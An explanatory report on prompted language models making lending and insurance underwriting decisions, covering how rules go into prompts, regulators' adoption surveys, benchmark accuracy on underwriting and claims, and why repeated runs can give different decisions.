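# Regulated decisions made by prompted language models in insurance and lending

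## What does it mean to put a lending or insurance rule in a prompt?

Underwriting is deciding whether to lend to or insure an applicant, and on what terms. People once did nearly all of it by hand from written manuals, but lenders and insurers have since moved much of the routine work into software. This software includes rule engines, which apply eligibility or pricing rules written as code, and scoring models, which turn an applicant's data into a risk score. Analysts fit the scoring models to the outcomes of past loans or policies.

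A large language model can also do this work. It is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue the text it is given, called the prompt. A lender can write its rule into the prompt in plain English, add the applicant's data, and have the model return an answer. A prompted decision is an approval, refusal, referral or price that a language model produces or recommends by following rules in its prompt.

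US state insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose committee papers (NAIC, 2026) similarly divide AI by type of work. Predictive AI scores, ranks, classifies or flags. Generative AI, which includes language models, creates new content, for instance by summarizing a document or pulling details out of it, and its output "can sound confident when it is wrong". In a prompted decision, the firm uses a generative model to classify, which is predictive work under this division.

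### From application to decision

Loans and insurance policies go through much the same steps. The firm collects an application form, along with credit reports, payslips and bank statements for a loan, or claims history, building details and medical records for a policy. It checks eligibility, meaning whether the applicant meets the conditions for the product. It then sets an interest rate or a premium. In many lines of US insurance, the premium must follow the insurer's rate filing, which is the set of rates and rating rules it has submitted to a state regulator. The firm sends cases that the rules do not settle to a human underwriter, which is called referral. Finally, it tells the applicant the result.

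Straight-through processing is insurers' term for handling a case from form to result without human involvement. In *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026) built an experimental version for small-business insurance that accepts, rejects or refers each application. Referral is important in such designs because it is where applications missing a decisive fact should go.

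A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, religion or age, that a statute forbids or restricts as a basis for decisions. The list of traits differs between products. For example, a life insurer may charge by age, but a US lender may use age only within narrow limits. Disparate treatment means treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means that a neutral rule harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification, and not every statute forbids it. An adverse action is a refusal, or an offer on worse terms, that requires a US lender or insurer to send the applicant a notice. The content of the notice depends on the statute.

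### One rule, written three ways

Take an invented rule. A lender wants to refuse any applicant whose debt payments exceed 43% of income, unless the applicant's savings cover six months of payments. As code in a rule engine, it might look like this:

```
ratio  = monthly_payments / monthly_income
months = savings / monthly_payments

if ratio > 0.43 and months < 6:
    result = "refuse"
else:
    result = "continue"
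```

The code's logic is complete, and the same numbers always give the same result, but the code doesn't specify where the numbers come from. Suppose an applicant earns $5,000 a month and would pay $2,300 a month on all debts, including $1,400 for the new loan. The debt-to-income ratio is 46%, so the decision depends on savings. The applicant has $9,000 in long-standing deposits, $5,000 that a parent gave last week, and $12,000 in a retirement account.

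| What the lender counts | Savings | Monthly payments | Months covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits, against all debts | $9,000 | $2,300 | 3.9 | Refuse |
| Deposits and gift, against all debts | $14,000 | $2,300 | 6.1 | Continue |
| Deposits and retirement account, against all debts | $21,000 | $2,300 | 9.1 | Continue |
| Deposits, against the new loan only | $9,000 | $1,400 | 6.4 | Continue |

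The one-sentence rule fits all four readings. To run it as code, a programmer must pick one, or at least connect the variable "savings" to a database field, and every applicant then gets that reading. The choice may be poor, and it may sit in a data feed that nobody has looked at for years, but an auditor can find it.

A scoring model treats the same two quantities differently. An analyst fits weights to past loans and might arrive at a formula such as

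```
z = -4 + 5 × ratio - 0.1 × months
probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(-z))
```

with a policy of refusing anyone whose probability of default is above 10%. On the first reading in the table, the applicant comes out at 11.0% and the lender refuses. If the gift counts, the figure is 9.0% and the application goes on. The analyst, like the programmer, had to define savings before starting. The thing that has gone missing is the rule. No 43% line exists anywhere in the formula: an applicant with a ratio of 42% and no savings, whom the written rule would let through, gets 13.0% and a refusal. So does an applicant with a ratio of 60% and exactly six months of savings, at 16.8%, although the "unless" clause was written for that person. The weights reflect what happened to earlier borrowers, and they trade one quantity against the other smoothly where the rule has a cliff. A lender that wants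 the cliff puts a rule engine after the scoring model.

In the prompt, the rule keeps its original wording:

> You assess applications for personal loans. Refuse the application if the applicant's debt payments exceed 43% of income, unless the applicant's savings cover six months of payments. Answer "approve", "refuse" or "refer" and give the reason. The application form, bank statements and correspondence follow.

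This prompt runs immediately, without anyone having chosen a row of the table. The model interprets "savings" anew each time it reads a file, so the meaning may change from one applicant to the next. The prompt also does not specify whether income is before or after tax, whether overtime counts, what happens when a bank statement is missing, or whether a letter about a recent divorce should carry any weight. It leaves the division and the comparison to a program that works by continuing text.

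A careful lender will close these gaps by adding definitions, and each definition brings the prompt closer to the code. That leaves little reason to use a language model for the arithmetic. A prompt is more useful for reading the documents, because nobody can list in advance every way a parent's gift might appear on a bank statement or a bakery might mention that it also does deep-frying. Richardson and colleagues write that a rule engine suits known logic once the facts are available, while a language model helps when the facts are in messy business descriptions or underwriting notes, or must be inferred from several fields. They caution against drawing this distinction too sharply, since working systems mix the two.

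Real underwriting manuals are far longer than one sentence. *Control-Data Flow Separation* (2026), a study of how to improve prompts, tested life-style medical underwriting with a synthetic manual. The manual had 28 chapters, one for each health condition, with nested tables like those in real manuals.

A firm can paste such a manual into the prompt whole, or it can use retrieval, which looks up the relevant passages and adds only those. In the usual procedure, as Richardson and colleagues describe it, the system turns the query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, searches a database for passages with similar numbers, and inserts the closest matches into the prompt before the model answers. If the search returns an irrelevant or outdated passage, the model works from the wrong rule.

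Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness a model uses when choosing its next word. At zero, the model takes the most likely word, but its answers may still differ between runs, for reasons covered with the evidence on consistency.

Since September 2026, firms have also been able to buy decision models, which are hosted models that choose from a fixed list and return the choice with a probability, but write no free text. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, compared 14 of them, including TypeSafe's Jev, on judging the quality of AI-written answers, which is quite different from judging loan applicants. A lender could give such a model the invented rule and the applicant's file and receive an output such as "refuse, 0.81" without a reason.

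With either type of model, the firm's rules and the applicant's documents share one input, so text in a document can influence the outcome.

### Four jobs for a language model

"Using AI in underwriting" can mean that a model extracts facts, recommends a result, makes the decision, or writes the explanation. The firm's legal exposure depends heavily on which of these tasks it gives the model.

Extraction is the narrowest job. In *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025) had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, read the descriptions of 3,000 synthetic workers' compensation claims and return the number of injured body parts, the main one, and the cause of injury for each. The model used 224 different wordings for the body part and 175 for the cause, which they sorted into 8 and 13 categories with fixed code. On 100 claims that they labeled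 themselves, the model had the right category for 91% of body parts and 83% of causes. Adding the extracted facts to an ordinary statistical model of claim costs reduced its prediction error on unseen claims by 18.2%.

The extracted facts were useful even though about one cause in six was wrong. That error rate works for a cost forecast because the errors partly cancel out over many claims. But an applicant has only one application, and one misread bank statement can get it rejected. The prompt in this example also shows how easily a rule can be left unclear. One instruction was to infer a missing cause from context where possible, and another, a few lines later, was to add no interpretation beyond the text.

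When the model only extracts facts from documents, the rule stays in code that the firm can print out and defend. The risk is that the model gets those facts wrong. A refusal letter may describe the rule correctly but be wrong about the person because the model read $900 where the statement had $9,000. Such errors can also lead to discrimination if the model reads some groups' documents less accurately than others'.

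A model that recommends goes further by applying the rule, but an underwriter makes the final decision. This helps protect the firm if the underwriter opens the file and sometimes disagrees. If the underwriter accepts nearly every recommendation, the model's errors and biases reach applicants, and a regulator may reasonably ask who made the decision. The answer has direct legal consequences in Europe and Britain, where data protection law requires extra safeguards for significant decisions that a machine makes alone.

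If the model decides, nobody reviews the case before the result takes effect. Every duty then applies to how the model handled that file: whether a protected characteristic played a part, whether an insurance price matches the rate filing, and whether the firm can later show how the decision was reached. Discrimination law still binds a lender when software makes the choice. Some designers avoid the problem by enforcing the strictest rules outside the model. *Governing the Edge* (2026) presents a prototype for commercial property and vehicle insurance in which language-model agents gather and check the paperwork, while ordinary code enforces the hard stops among its ten compliance rules. The rationale is that underwriters spend most of their time on administration and only a small part on judging risk, so automation should target the administration. In the paper's worked scenario, about 40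 minutes of manual work falls to a few minutes.

Writing the explanation carries its own risk, although it looks like the most harmless of the four jobs. The risk exists even when a rule engine made the decision and the model only drafts the letter. US law requires true reasons for many refusals, so a letter that gives the wrong reason can put a lender in breach even if the refusal was sound. The risk grows when the same model both decides and explains, because the reason it writes is also generated text and may not be what caused the decision.

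The invented prompt above has the model do all four jobs in a single call: find the savings, apply the rule, return the result and give the reason. This is convenient but makes errors hard to locate. If the model instead returns the savings figure as a separate step, a clerk can check it against the bank statement before the rule is applied.

### How far lenders and insurers have gone

Most of the public evidence comes from regulators' surveys, and it points to a great deal of assistance and very little automatic decision-making.

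The most recent is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, 196 firms replied and 86% of them used AI. Generative AI made up 56% of the AI systems they reported. Of the firms, 105 answered detailed questions on agents, which are systems that plan steps and call other software to carry them out. Among these 105 firms, 80% used agents to support decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

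Even counting plans for the coming year, at most 9% of the firms expected to give agents sensitive tasks such as placing trades, starting payments or approving outcomes for customers. This is the closest figure to a measure of prompted decisions, and it is lower than headlines about adoption would suggest. It is imperfect because "approving customer outcomes" could cover a complaint as well as a loan, the sample includes investment firms that neither lend nor insure, and a firm that sends a file to a language model and gets back "refuse" may not consider that an agent. The 46% is also ambiguous, since "within predefined rules" could describe anything from filing a document to declining an application.

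The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EU's insurance supervisory authority, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries. Its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) found that nearly two-thirds of them were using generative AI, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. Of the reported uses, 64% were internal, and these included extracting and recommending jobs, such as pulling data from medical reports and assisting underwriters. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that only 84 of 957 uses involved agents, mainly in early development, and that insurers expect agents to spread in underwriting and claims over three to five years. In *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, Mitton and Smith (2026) interpret the same results as showing limited appetite for letting agents work without a person in the loop.

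DLA Piper also reports that some 38% of insurers adapt the models with retrieval and 21% with fine-tuning, which means training a model further on the firm's own data. Another 27% use the model unmodified, so any house rule it is to follow has to be in the prompt.

The American figures are less informative about language models. The NAIC told the New York State Assembly that about 92% of health insurers, 88% of auto insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers used AI or planned to. The surveys covered AI and machine learning in general, so an insurer with a conventional scoring model counts as a user. They were also conducted at different times. The NAIC questioned health insurers between November 2024 and January 2025, but selected life insurers by their 2021 premiums. Humphreys, one of the commissioners responsible, acknowledged that the time gap skews the comparison, according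 to InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules*.

The older surveys give some idea of which parts of the business use the tools. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC* article reported that, of 194 home insurers, 47% were using AI for underwriting and 35% for rating, or setting premiums. InsuranceNewsNet's *58% of life insurers use artificial intelligence or are interested* reported that some life insurers used it to "augment" a task and others to "automate" it. Automated decisions were thus already common with older methods. In an earlier Bank of England survey covered by The Stack, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, and one in 50 was fully autonomous. A firm can therefore automate many decisions and use generative AI widely without a language model ever having refused anyone.

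There is even less public evidence about US lenders. National Mortgage News' *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works* stated that lenders were not relying on AI for key decisions in making mortgages. The writer presumably meant language models, since mortgage lenders have long used automated scoring. The claim is a single sentence, without figures, in a trade publication's article about an experiment on GPT-4 and models of its generation, and much may have changed since.

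Firms appear to have at least written such prompts. The industry partner in *Control-Data Flow Separation* supplied its own underwriting prompt as a baseline, along with 91 synthetic medical summaries that an underwriter had rated under the partner's internal guidelines. It is unknown whether that prompt has ever been used on a real applicant. Published surveys don't report how many loans prompted models have refused, how many premiums they have set, or how often underwriters overrule their recommendations. Lenders and insurers have these figures or could produce them from their logs, but no named firm appears to have published any of them.

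## Do language models apply a written underwriting rule correctly?

Language models usually apply a written underwriting rule correctly, but they make enough errors to matter. In published tests, the better models reach the right underwriting or claims decision in roughly 75% to 90% of cases. Scores come close to 100% only when someone has already put the facts into clean fields, so the model just has to apply the rule.

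### The Brigham Young experiment

Richardson and colleagues at Brigham Young University ran the most complete test of underwriting itself, using the business owner policy, a package of property and liability cover for small firms. They used a language model to write a 143-page guidebook for 127 business types, with 16 requirements for every applicant and six more for each type. One clause excludes restaurants that earn more than half their revenue from alcohol, unless they add a liquor-liability rider.

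The team generated five applications for each business type, 635 in all, and reviewers checked the applications and the expected answers. The team then compared three methods. The first was a single prompt containing the application and a fixed portion of the guidebook. The second, simple retrieval, searched the guidebook once, using the business type and the description of operations. The third was a multi-step pipeline with three agents. One agent sorted applications into clear and unclear, another worked out what an unclear application lacked and looked for it, and the third handled cases that needed a derived figure. Only the pipeline could consult simulated third-party data, such as property summaries and public business descriptions.

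With GPT-5.2, the stronger of the two OpenAI models tested, the shares of correct decisions were as follows.

| Application | Single prompt | Simple retrieval | Multi-step pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every requirement | 96.9% | 95.3% | 100.0% |
| Openly breaks one rule | 84.3% | 83.5% | 81.9% |
| Needs two or more facts combined | 70.1% | 66.1% | 78.0% |
| Lacks a fact that third-party data supply | 80.3% | 85.8% | 88.2% |
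| Lacks a fact that no source supplies | 56.7% | 53.5% | 84.3% |
| All 635 applications | 77.6% | 76.9% | 86.5% |

The design of the workflow mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper model than GPT-5.2, scored 73.4% with the single prompt and 85.1% in the multi-step pipeline, well above GPT-5.2 with the single prompt. The pipeline was slower, taking 4.72 seconds per application with GPT-5.2, compared with 1.64 seconds for the single prompt. It also did not improve results on open violations, where every design got about one case in six wrong.

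### Where a simple rule goes wrong

One of the study's examples is a market that leases 12,000 square feet. According to the application, the front half is used for specialty grocery sales and the rest for office and storage. The guidebook accepts specialty groceries only when the grocery portion occupies less than 5,000 square feet. To decide the case, a model has to

1. find the clause on grocery operations;
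2. notice that the limit applies to the grocery portion and not to the whole premises;
3. turn "the front half" into a share of 50%;
4. multiply 12,000 by 0.5 to get 6,000;
5. compare 6,000 with 5,000 and refuse.

A model that makes a mistake at the second step compares the total area of 12,000 square feet with the limit of 5,000 and also refuses. An accuracy score counts this correct answer as a success even though the reasoning is wrong. The same mistake leads to a wrong decision in another of the study's examples, a market of 8,000 square feet with groceries in one third of it. The grocery area is about 2,667 square feet, so the business is eligible, but a model that used the total area would refuse it.

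Finding the right clause is only the first of the five steps, which is why simple retrieval did no better than the single prompt on applications that required combining facts. Retrieval got 84 of 127 right and the single prompt got 89, a gap too small to show that retrieval does harm.

Retrieval can also fail at the first step, because the clause that decides a case may be filed under a different subject from the one searched. Pokharel, Hassanzadeh and Agrawal (2026), in *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment*, studied whether health plans cover specific medical procedures. A search for an insulin pump tends to return text on diabetes education, but the governing clause is more likely to be under durable medical equipment. They trained a search model on passages that about 20 medical coding experts had marked as decisive. GPT-4.1 matched the human determination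 in 82% of cases when given the whole plan document, and in 92% when given only the passages the search model selected.

Retrieval can help a good deal when a governing text exists and the search finds it. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave models access to the selling guide of Fannie Mae, the US mortgage company whose standards many lenders follow. Accuracy on questions about mortgage files stayed the same or fell. They attribute this to the guide's content, which is mostly about procedure and does not settle questions such as whether a monthly Venmo payment to a roommate counts as rent.

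### When the deciding fact is missing

In the Brigham Young results, the single prompt and the multi-step pipeline differed most on 127 applications where the deciding fact was missing from both the application and the third-party data. For a grocery and cafe in a mixed-use building, for example, the missing fact might be the grocery's floor area. The correct decision was to refer these applications to a person. The single prompt referred 72 and wrongly accepted or refused the other 55, while the pipeline wrongly accepted or refused only 20. This group accounts for 35 of the 56 additional correct decisions the pipeline made overall.

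These forced answers are more serious than a clumsy or inexact sentence in the model's explanation, which an underwriter can correct if the decision is sound. A forced answer looks like any other acceptance or refusal, so the file never reaches the underwriter, the one person who might have noticed the missing information. The insurer may then take on a business that its own rules exclude, or an owner may lose cover because of a floor area that nobody measured. An unnecessary referral, by comparison, only takes some of an underwriter's time.

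The pipeline did better because it checked for missing facts in a separate step with its own outcome. A single prompt can include the instruction "refer if anything is missing", but the model then has to identify the decisive fact, detect that it is missing and decide the case in one answer.

It is uncertain how far these figures carry over to a real insurer, because a language model generated the guidebook and applications, and the rules are tidier than real ones. Actual business owner policies can involve hundreds of variables, old databases and conflicting evidence. Both models have also since been superseded. The study scored explanations by how similar in meaning they were to a reference explanation (0.709 out of 1 for the single prompt, 0.779 for the pipeline). Two explanations that differ only in a crucial number can get almost the same score, and the measure cannot show whether the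 stated reason caused the decision.

A less obvious weakness is that the answer key has no acceptances among applications with a missing or derived fact. After review, it contained 127 acceptances, 345 refusals and 163 referrals, and all 127 acceptances were applications that met every requirement. A model that leans toward refusing difficult cases would do well on such a test, which may be why the single prompt got 80.3% of the third-party cases right without seeing the third-party data. For the same reason, the study can't show whether any of the three designs would approve an eligible business whose eligibility has to be worked out, like the 8,000-square-foot market.

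### Other tests, and newer models

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Design, Results and Industry Implications*, found the same weakness in connecting a rule to a customer when they tested 11 models on a Chinese benchmark of 14,430 insurance questions. General-purpose models did poorly on underwriting and claims decisions. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 60.49 out of 100, which the researchers attributed to its failure to combine a customer's declared high blood pressure with the product's underwriting conditions. The same model scored 85.52 in the broader category that included those decisions, the second-highest of the 11, so an insurer choosing a model by that broader score would have missed the problem. On predicting disease risk from medical examination reports, a task close to life and health underwriting, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.09 and DeepSeek-R1 49.15, although both ranked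 near the top overall.

Newer models still make errors when a decision depends on many rules at once. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six of them on 3,780 synthetic claims in motor, property and health insurance. Assessing a claim is similar to underwriting an application, because both require the model to establish the facts, check conditions and exceptions, and decide. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly, but it judged every rule correctly in only 36.9% of cases, the highest share of the six.

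Simple multiplication accounts for most of that drop. A case involves about 23 rules on average, and if errors fall independently, the chance of getting all 23 right is

```
0.955^23 ≈ 0.35
```

An underwriting manual with dozens of conditions poses the same problem. But many errors do not affect the outcome, because a claim that fails on one ground is still refused even if the model misjudges another. The models correctly decided whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%.

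Four claims experts reviewed about a tenth of the material and decided 97% of those cases correctly. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because the experts could see the individual rules throughout, while the models had only the claim file when deciding whether to pay. The 80% therefore reflects general insurance judgment as well as rule-following.

A language model's general knowledge can lead it to misapply a firm's own rules. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as assistants to a simulated commercial underwriter, with guidelines written for a fictional insurer. The share of correct answers ranged from 30% to about 90%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring highest. When asked to recommend products, two smaller OpenAI models named products that were not in the guidelines in 58% to 66% of cases.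 These models then asked the underwriter for information relevant only to those products. This kind of error is more likely when an insurer's rules differ from industry custom, and it may be hard to spot because the answer sounds like ordinary insurance practice.

The mortgage tests by Toles and colleagues concern an earlier stage, reading the file. They wrote 188 test cases from questions that loan officers had put to a working chatbot, such as which deposits count as large. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with an F1 score of 80.8%. F1 falls when a model lists transactions that don't belong and when it leaves out ones that do. In this test, models mostly listed too many. The researchers read all 36 of Gemini's faulty answers to questions that asked for a list of transactions:

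| Type of error | Share of the 36 |
|---|---|
| Misclassified a transaction, such as a personal loan taken for a "buy now, pay later" purchase | 33.3% |
| Failed to match amounts, such as accepting rent payments above the declared total | 27.8% |
| Lacked domain knowledge, such as assuming that every wire transfer is international | 22.2% |
| Misread a condition in the question | 11.1% |
| Other | 5.6% |

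Asking Gemini to rate its confidence in each transaction, and keeping only those it was most certain about, raised its score to 83.6%. The filter may not account for the whole increase, because the new prompt also told the model to think out loud and state its assumptions, while the original had told it not to think out loud.

Results are very different when models receive the facts of each case as labeled fields. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models this way on a construction insurance wording with nested exceptions. The wording excludes the cost of repairing a defective part but covers other property that the failure damages. It also excludes property damaged only to reach the defect, except on projects of £100 million or more. If the defect is in the design, that exception applies only from £500 million. In April 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus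 4.7 each answered all 74 cases correctly. On 20 further cases built to be difficult, GPT-5.4 again made no errors when set to reason briefly before answering. Three other configurations each got one or two wrong, and all three wrongly granted cover in the same case.

The researchers work for Aethis, which makes rule software, so they had no incentive to find a result this favorable to the models. The answer key is more open to doubt, because one of the researchers, who is not a lawyer, wrote the construction cases and no construction insurance specialist checked them. Even so, the contrast with the mortgage and small-business tests suggests that current models can follow quite intricate rules, and that much of the remaining difficulty is in establishing the facts.

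### Letting code apply the rule

A hybrid design confines the model to extracting facts and leaves the decision to a rule engine. Zhou and colleagues expect insurers to move toward a similar division, with the model interpreting what customers want. For the grocery, the model would return two values, the area of the premises and the share used for groceries, and the code would do the rest:

```
if premises_area is missing or grocery_share is missing:
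    result = "refer"
elif premises_area × grocery_share >= 5000:
    result = "refuse"
else:
    result = "continue"
```

This removes some errors and moves or leaves others.

| Error | What happens to it in the hybrid design |
|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | Disappears |
| Limit applied to the whole premises | Disappears, if the programmer read the clause correctly |
| Decision made without a needed fact | Disappears, if the model reports the fact as missing |
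| Misread or invented fact | Remains |
| Condition left out of the rule | Remains, and now affects every applicant it concerns |

The third row is the weak point. The code cannot calculate a result when a value is missing, so it must refer the case. But a model that would have guessed the decision may instead guess the grocery share, and the code would accept a plausible value such as 0.5. Such guesses are easier to catch if the model must also return the sentence that supports each value.

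Figures in *InsClaimBench* give a rough idea of how many wrong payment decisions could be avoided if the model judged each rule and code combined the judgments. The benchmark's answer key derives each payment decision from the individual rule judgments by fixed logic. GPT-5.6 Sol made the wrong payment decision in about 20% of cases. In a quarter of those, it had judged every rule correctly, so code would have reached the right decision. In the rest, it had misjudged at least one rule, so code might have repeated the error. Code would also have introduced some errors, because in 48% of all cases the model misjudged at least one rule but still made the right payment decision when asked directly. The benchmark did not test combining the model's judgments with code, so the net effect is unknown.

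Writing the rules as code introduces new errors, particularly if a language model writes them. In the health coverage study by Pokharel and colleagues, GPT-4.1 turned plan documents into coded rules, which then decided each procedure without further use of a model. The coded rules were right 87% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% for models that read the same retrieved passages directly. In 73.5% of the failures, the rule that was applied had the wrong logic, mostly because GPT-4.1 had left out a relevant attribute of the procedure. In the rest, no rule covered the case. Deciding 11,000 procedures cost $22 with the coded rules and $4,840 with the least expensive model, excluding the cost of training the search. A reviewer can also inspect the coded rules and, on finding an omitted attribute, add it once to correct every later case.

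Simpson and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own product. Its software guarantees that the rules run as written, but not that the system found all the relevant source text or that the coded rules match the text's meaning. To check that the meaning matches, they rely on test cases written by subject experts, which a set of rules must pass before anyone uses it.

If the work is poorly divided between code and a language model, the model can again be forced to give an answer. *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026) describes a loan process in which code approves applicants with a credit score above 0.60 and rejects the rest. The process calls a language model in two situations: when the loan exceeds 50,000, which raises the threshold to 0.75, and when the credit score is missing. Code could make the comparison in the first situation. In the second,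 the model has to approve or reject the applicant because the policy requires exactly one path and names only those two. The process should send applicants with missing scores to a person.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes an intermediate design that Austria's Erste Bank tried on real files. Claude Opus 4.8 turned the bank's corporate lending policy into a fixed list of 36 plain-language rules, which staff could inspect and correct. The model then checked each application against one rule at a time. It could also answer "missing information" or "manual review required" instead of guessing.

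Across 11 loan applications, the system found 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about, and some that reviewers had overlooked. It also raised false alarms, which Voboril did not count because sorting every finding into right and wrong would have taken too much expert time. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but marked the rule as met because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, the application listed covenants (conditions a borrower must keep to) from an earlier loan, and the model could not determine whether they applied to the new one, which a rule engine would also have needed to know.

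## Does the same application get the same decision twice?

Usually, but a firm cannot count on it. In most recent tests, models repeated their decision in about 94% to 100% of runs. A rule engine gives the same answer until someone changes the rule or the data, while a prompted decision can change for four reasons:

1. The software picks words partly at random.
2. The server rounds numbers differently depending on what else it is processing.
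3. The provider updates the model.
4. Someone changes the wording of the prompt or the layout of the application.

### Random sampling

A language model chooses each word by calculating a probability for every possible next word. At temperature zero, the software picks the most probable word. At higher temperatures, it draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If "approve" has a 60% probability and "refuse" has 40%, two runs on the same file at a temperature above zero can easily end differently.

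Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, tested whether repeated runs gave the same answer on 32 invented cases from lending, trading, money-laundering checks and portfolio management. The model was Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model run locally. At temperature zero, all five runs of every case agreed. With the temperature left unset, 13 of the 32 cases got more than one answer, and on average 91% of a case's runs gave its most common answer.

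Some hosted models no longer offer temperature zero, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 rejected Han's requests for it. The model still gave each case's usual answer in 959 of 960 runs. In the remaining run, it referred a credit application that was a clear approval and cited a single missed payment as the reason. Han rightly treats this single event as a counterexample and not as an estimate of the error rate. Such changes are hard to spot because a reviewer who saw only that run would have found a sensible referral with a sensible reason.

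### Why temperature zero is not enough

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains that answers can vary even at temperature zero because server load varies.

1. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. Suppose it keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010.
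2. A language model scores each possible next word by adding up long lists of numbers.
3. The server handles several customers' requests together, in a batch. When the batch is large, each processor core can do a whole sum by itself. When it is small, the software may split each sum between cores to keep them all busy.
4. The number of other requests therefore affects the order of the additions, and with it the last digits of the scores.
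5. This rarely matters, but if two words have almost the same score, the likeliest word can change.
6. Each later word depends on the earlier ones, so the two answers can drift apart from that point.

The lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip and got exactly the same result each time. This showed that parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed, cannot be the main cause. A server would also give the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests, but other customers' requests change between runs even when the applicant's file stays the same.

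The lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to a version of the software that always adds numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

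The 80 texts about Feynman's life can differ in wording but agree in substance, as when one says Queens and another says New York City. A lender cares whether the decision changes, and that depends partly on how much the model writes first. A one-word answer can diverge only at that word, but long reasoning can diverge at hundreds of points, and an early change of phrase can lead the model to interpret a bank statement differently. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, and that changing the number or type of GPUs can also change the answer.

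### Model updates

A provider can replace a model without the lender doing anything. Han ran the same 32 cases on four releases of Claude Opus that spanned 185 days. The second release gave the same decisions as the first. Agreement with the first release then fell to 91%, and every changed decision was more cautious. The third and fourth releases changed decisions on different cases, so a lender could not have identified the affected applicants from the overall agreement rate.

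Those were dated releases with their own names, so the test does not show how often providers change a model silently, though it can happen. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that a fault in its sampling code had caused random errors in Claude's output at certain batch sizes (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025, *LLM Output Drift*). A firm is also exposed to silent changes if it requests a model by a general name. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, sent their requests to "jev-latest", which means whatever version of the decision model Jev its maker currently serves. In their main runs, they did not record which version produced the output.

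Updating a scoring model can change its decisions too. Han fitted a simple one to home-equity loan data, then refitted it with more records. Its accuracy barely changed, but 23 of 1,937 applicants (1.2%) got a different result. But the lender chooses when to refit a scoring model and can keep the old one, which helps when an examiner later asks about a past decision.

### Wording and layout

Lenders hold most applicant data in tables, and someone has to decide how to turn a row into text for the model. The applicant from the first section could appear in any of these ways:

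| Layout | Text in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Labeled data | {monthly income: 5000, monthly payments: 2300, savings: 9000} |
| Short statements | monthly income is 5000, monthly payments is 2300, savings is 9000 |
| Ordinary sentence | An applicant earning $5,000 a month pays $2,300 on debts and has $9,000 saved. |

The facts are the same, but the different wording may change the probabilities the model gives to "approve" and "refuse". In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) tested layouts like these, along with plain lists and web-page code, on loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States. Ten open models had to predict each applicant's recorded outcome, such as whether the loan was a good or bad risk, without a lender's rule to follow.

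No layout was best for every model and dataset. On the Ghanaian data, Gemma 2 9B did best with short statements and Llama 3 70B with ordinary sentences. On the German data, two models trained on financial text did best with lists and simple text. In the default layout, which presents the application as labeled data, no language model beat a basic scoring model fitted to the same records. Adding two to eight solved examples to the prompt raised accuracy, and the remaining differences between layouts were modest. The layouts that tended to score highest also widened the gaps between men and women.

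The study supports the claim that layout affects performance, but it does not report how often decisions flip when the layout changes. Its main measure is an F1 score for a whole dataset, and a model may approve different people under two layouts with the same F1 score. All ten models are now old, and the test sets were small enough (about 123 applicants for Ghana) that a few changed decisions could move a score noticeably.

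*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested the effect of wording directly, using Jev to judge the quality of AI-written answers. Jev changed none of its decisions in 96 exact repeats. When the researchers reworded the instructions, intending to keep the same meaning, it changed four of 48, or about 8%. For a lender, rewording a prompt can therefore change more decisions than running the old prompt again. If details about the applicant that should not matter, such as a name, change the decision, that is a separate problem of unequal treatment.

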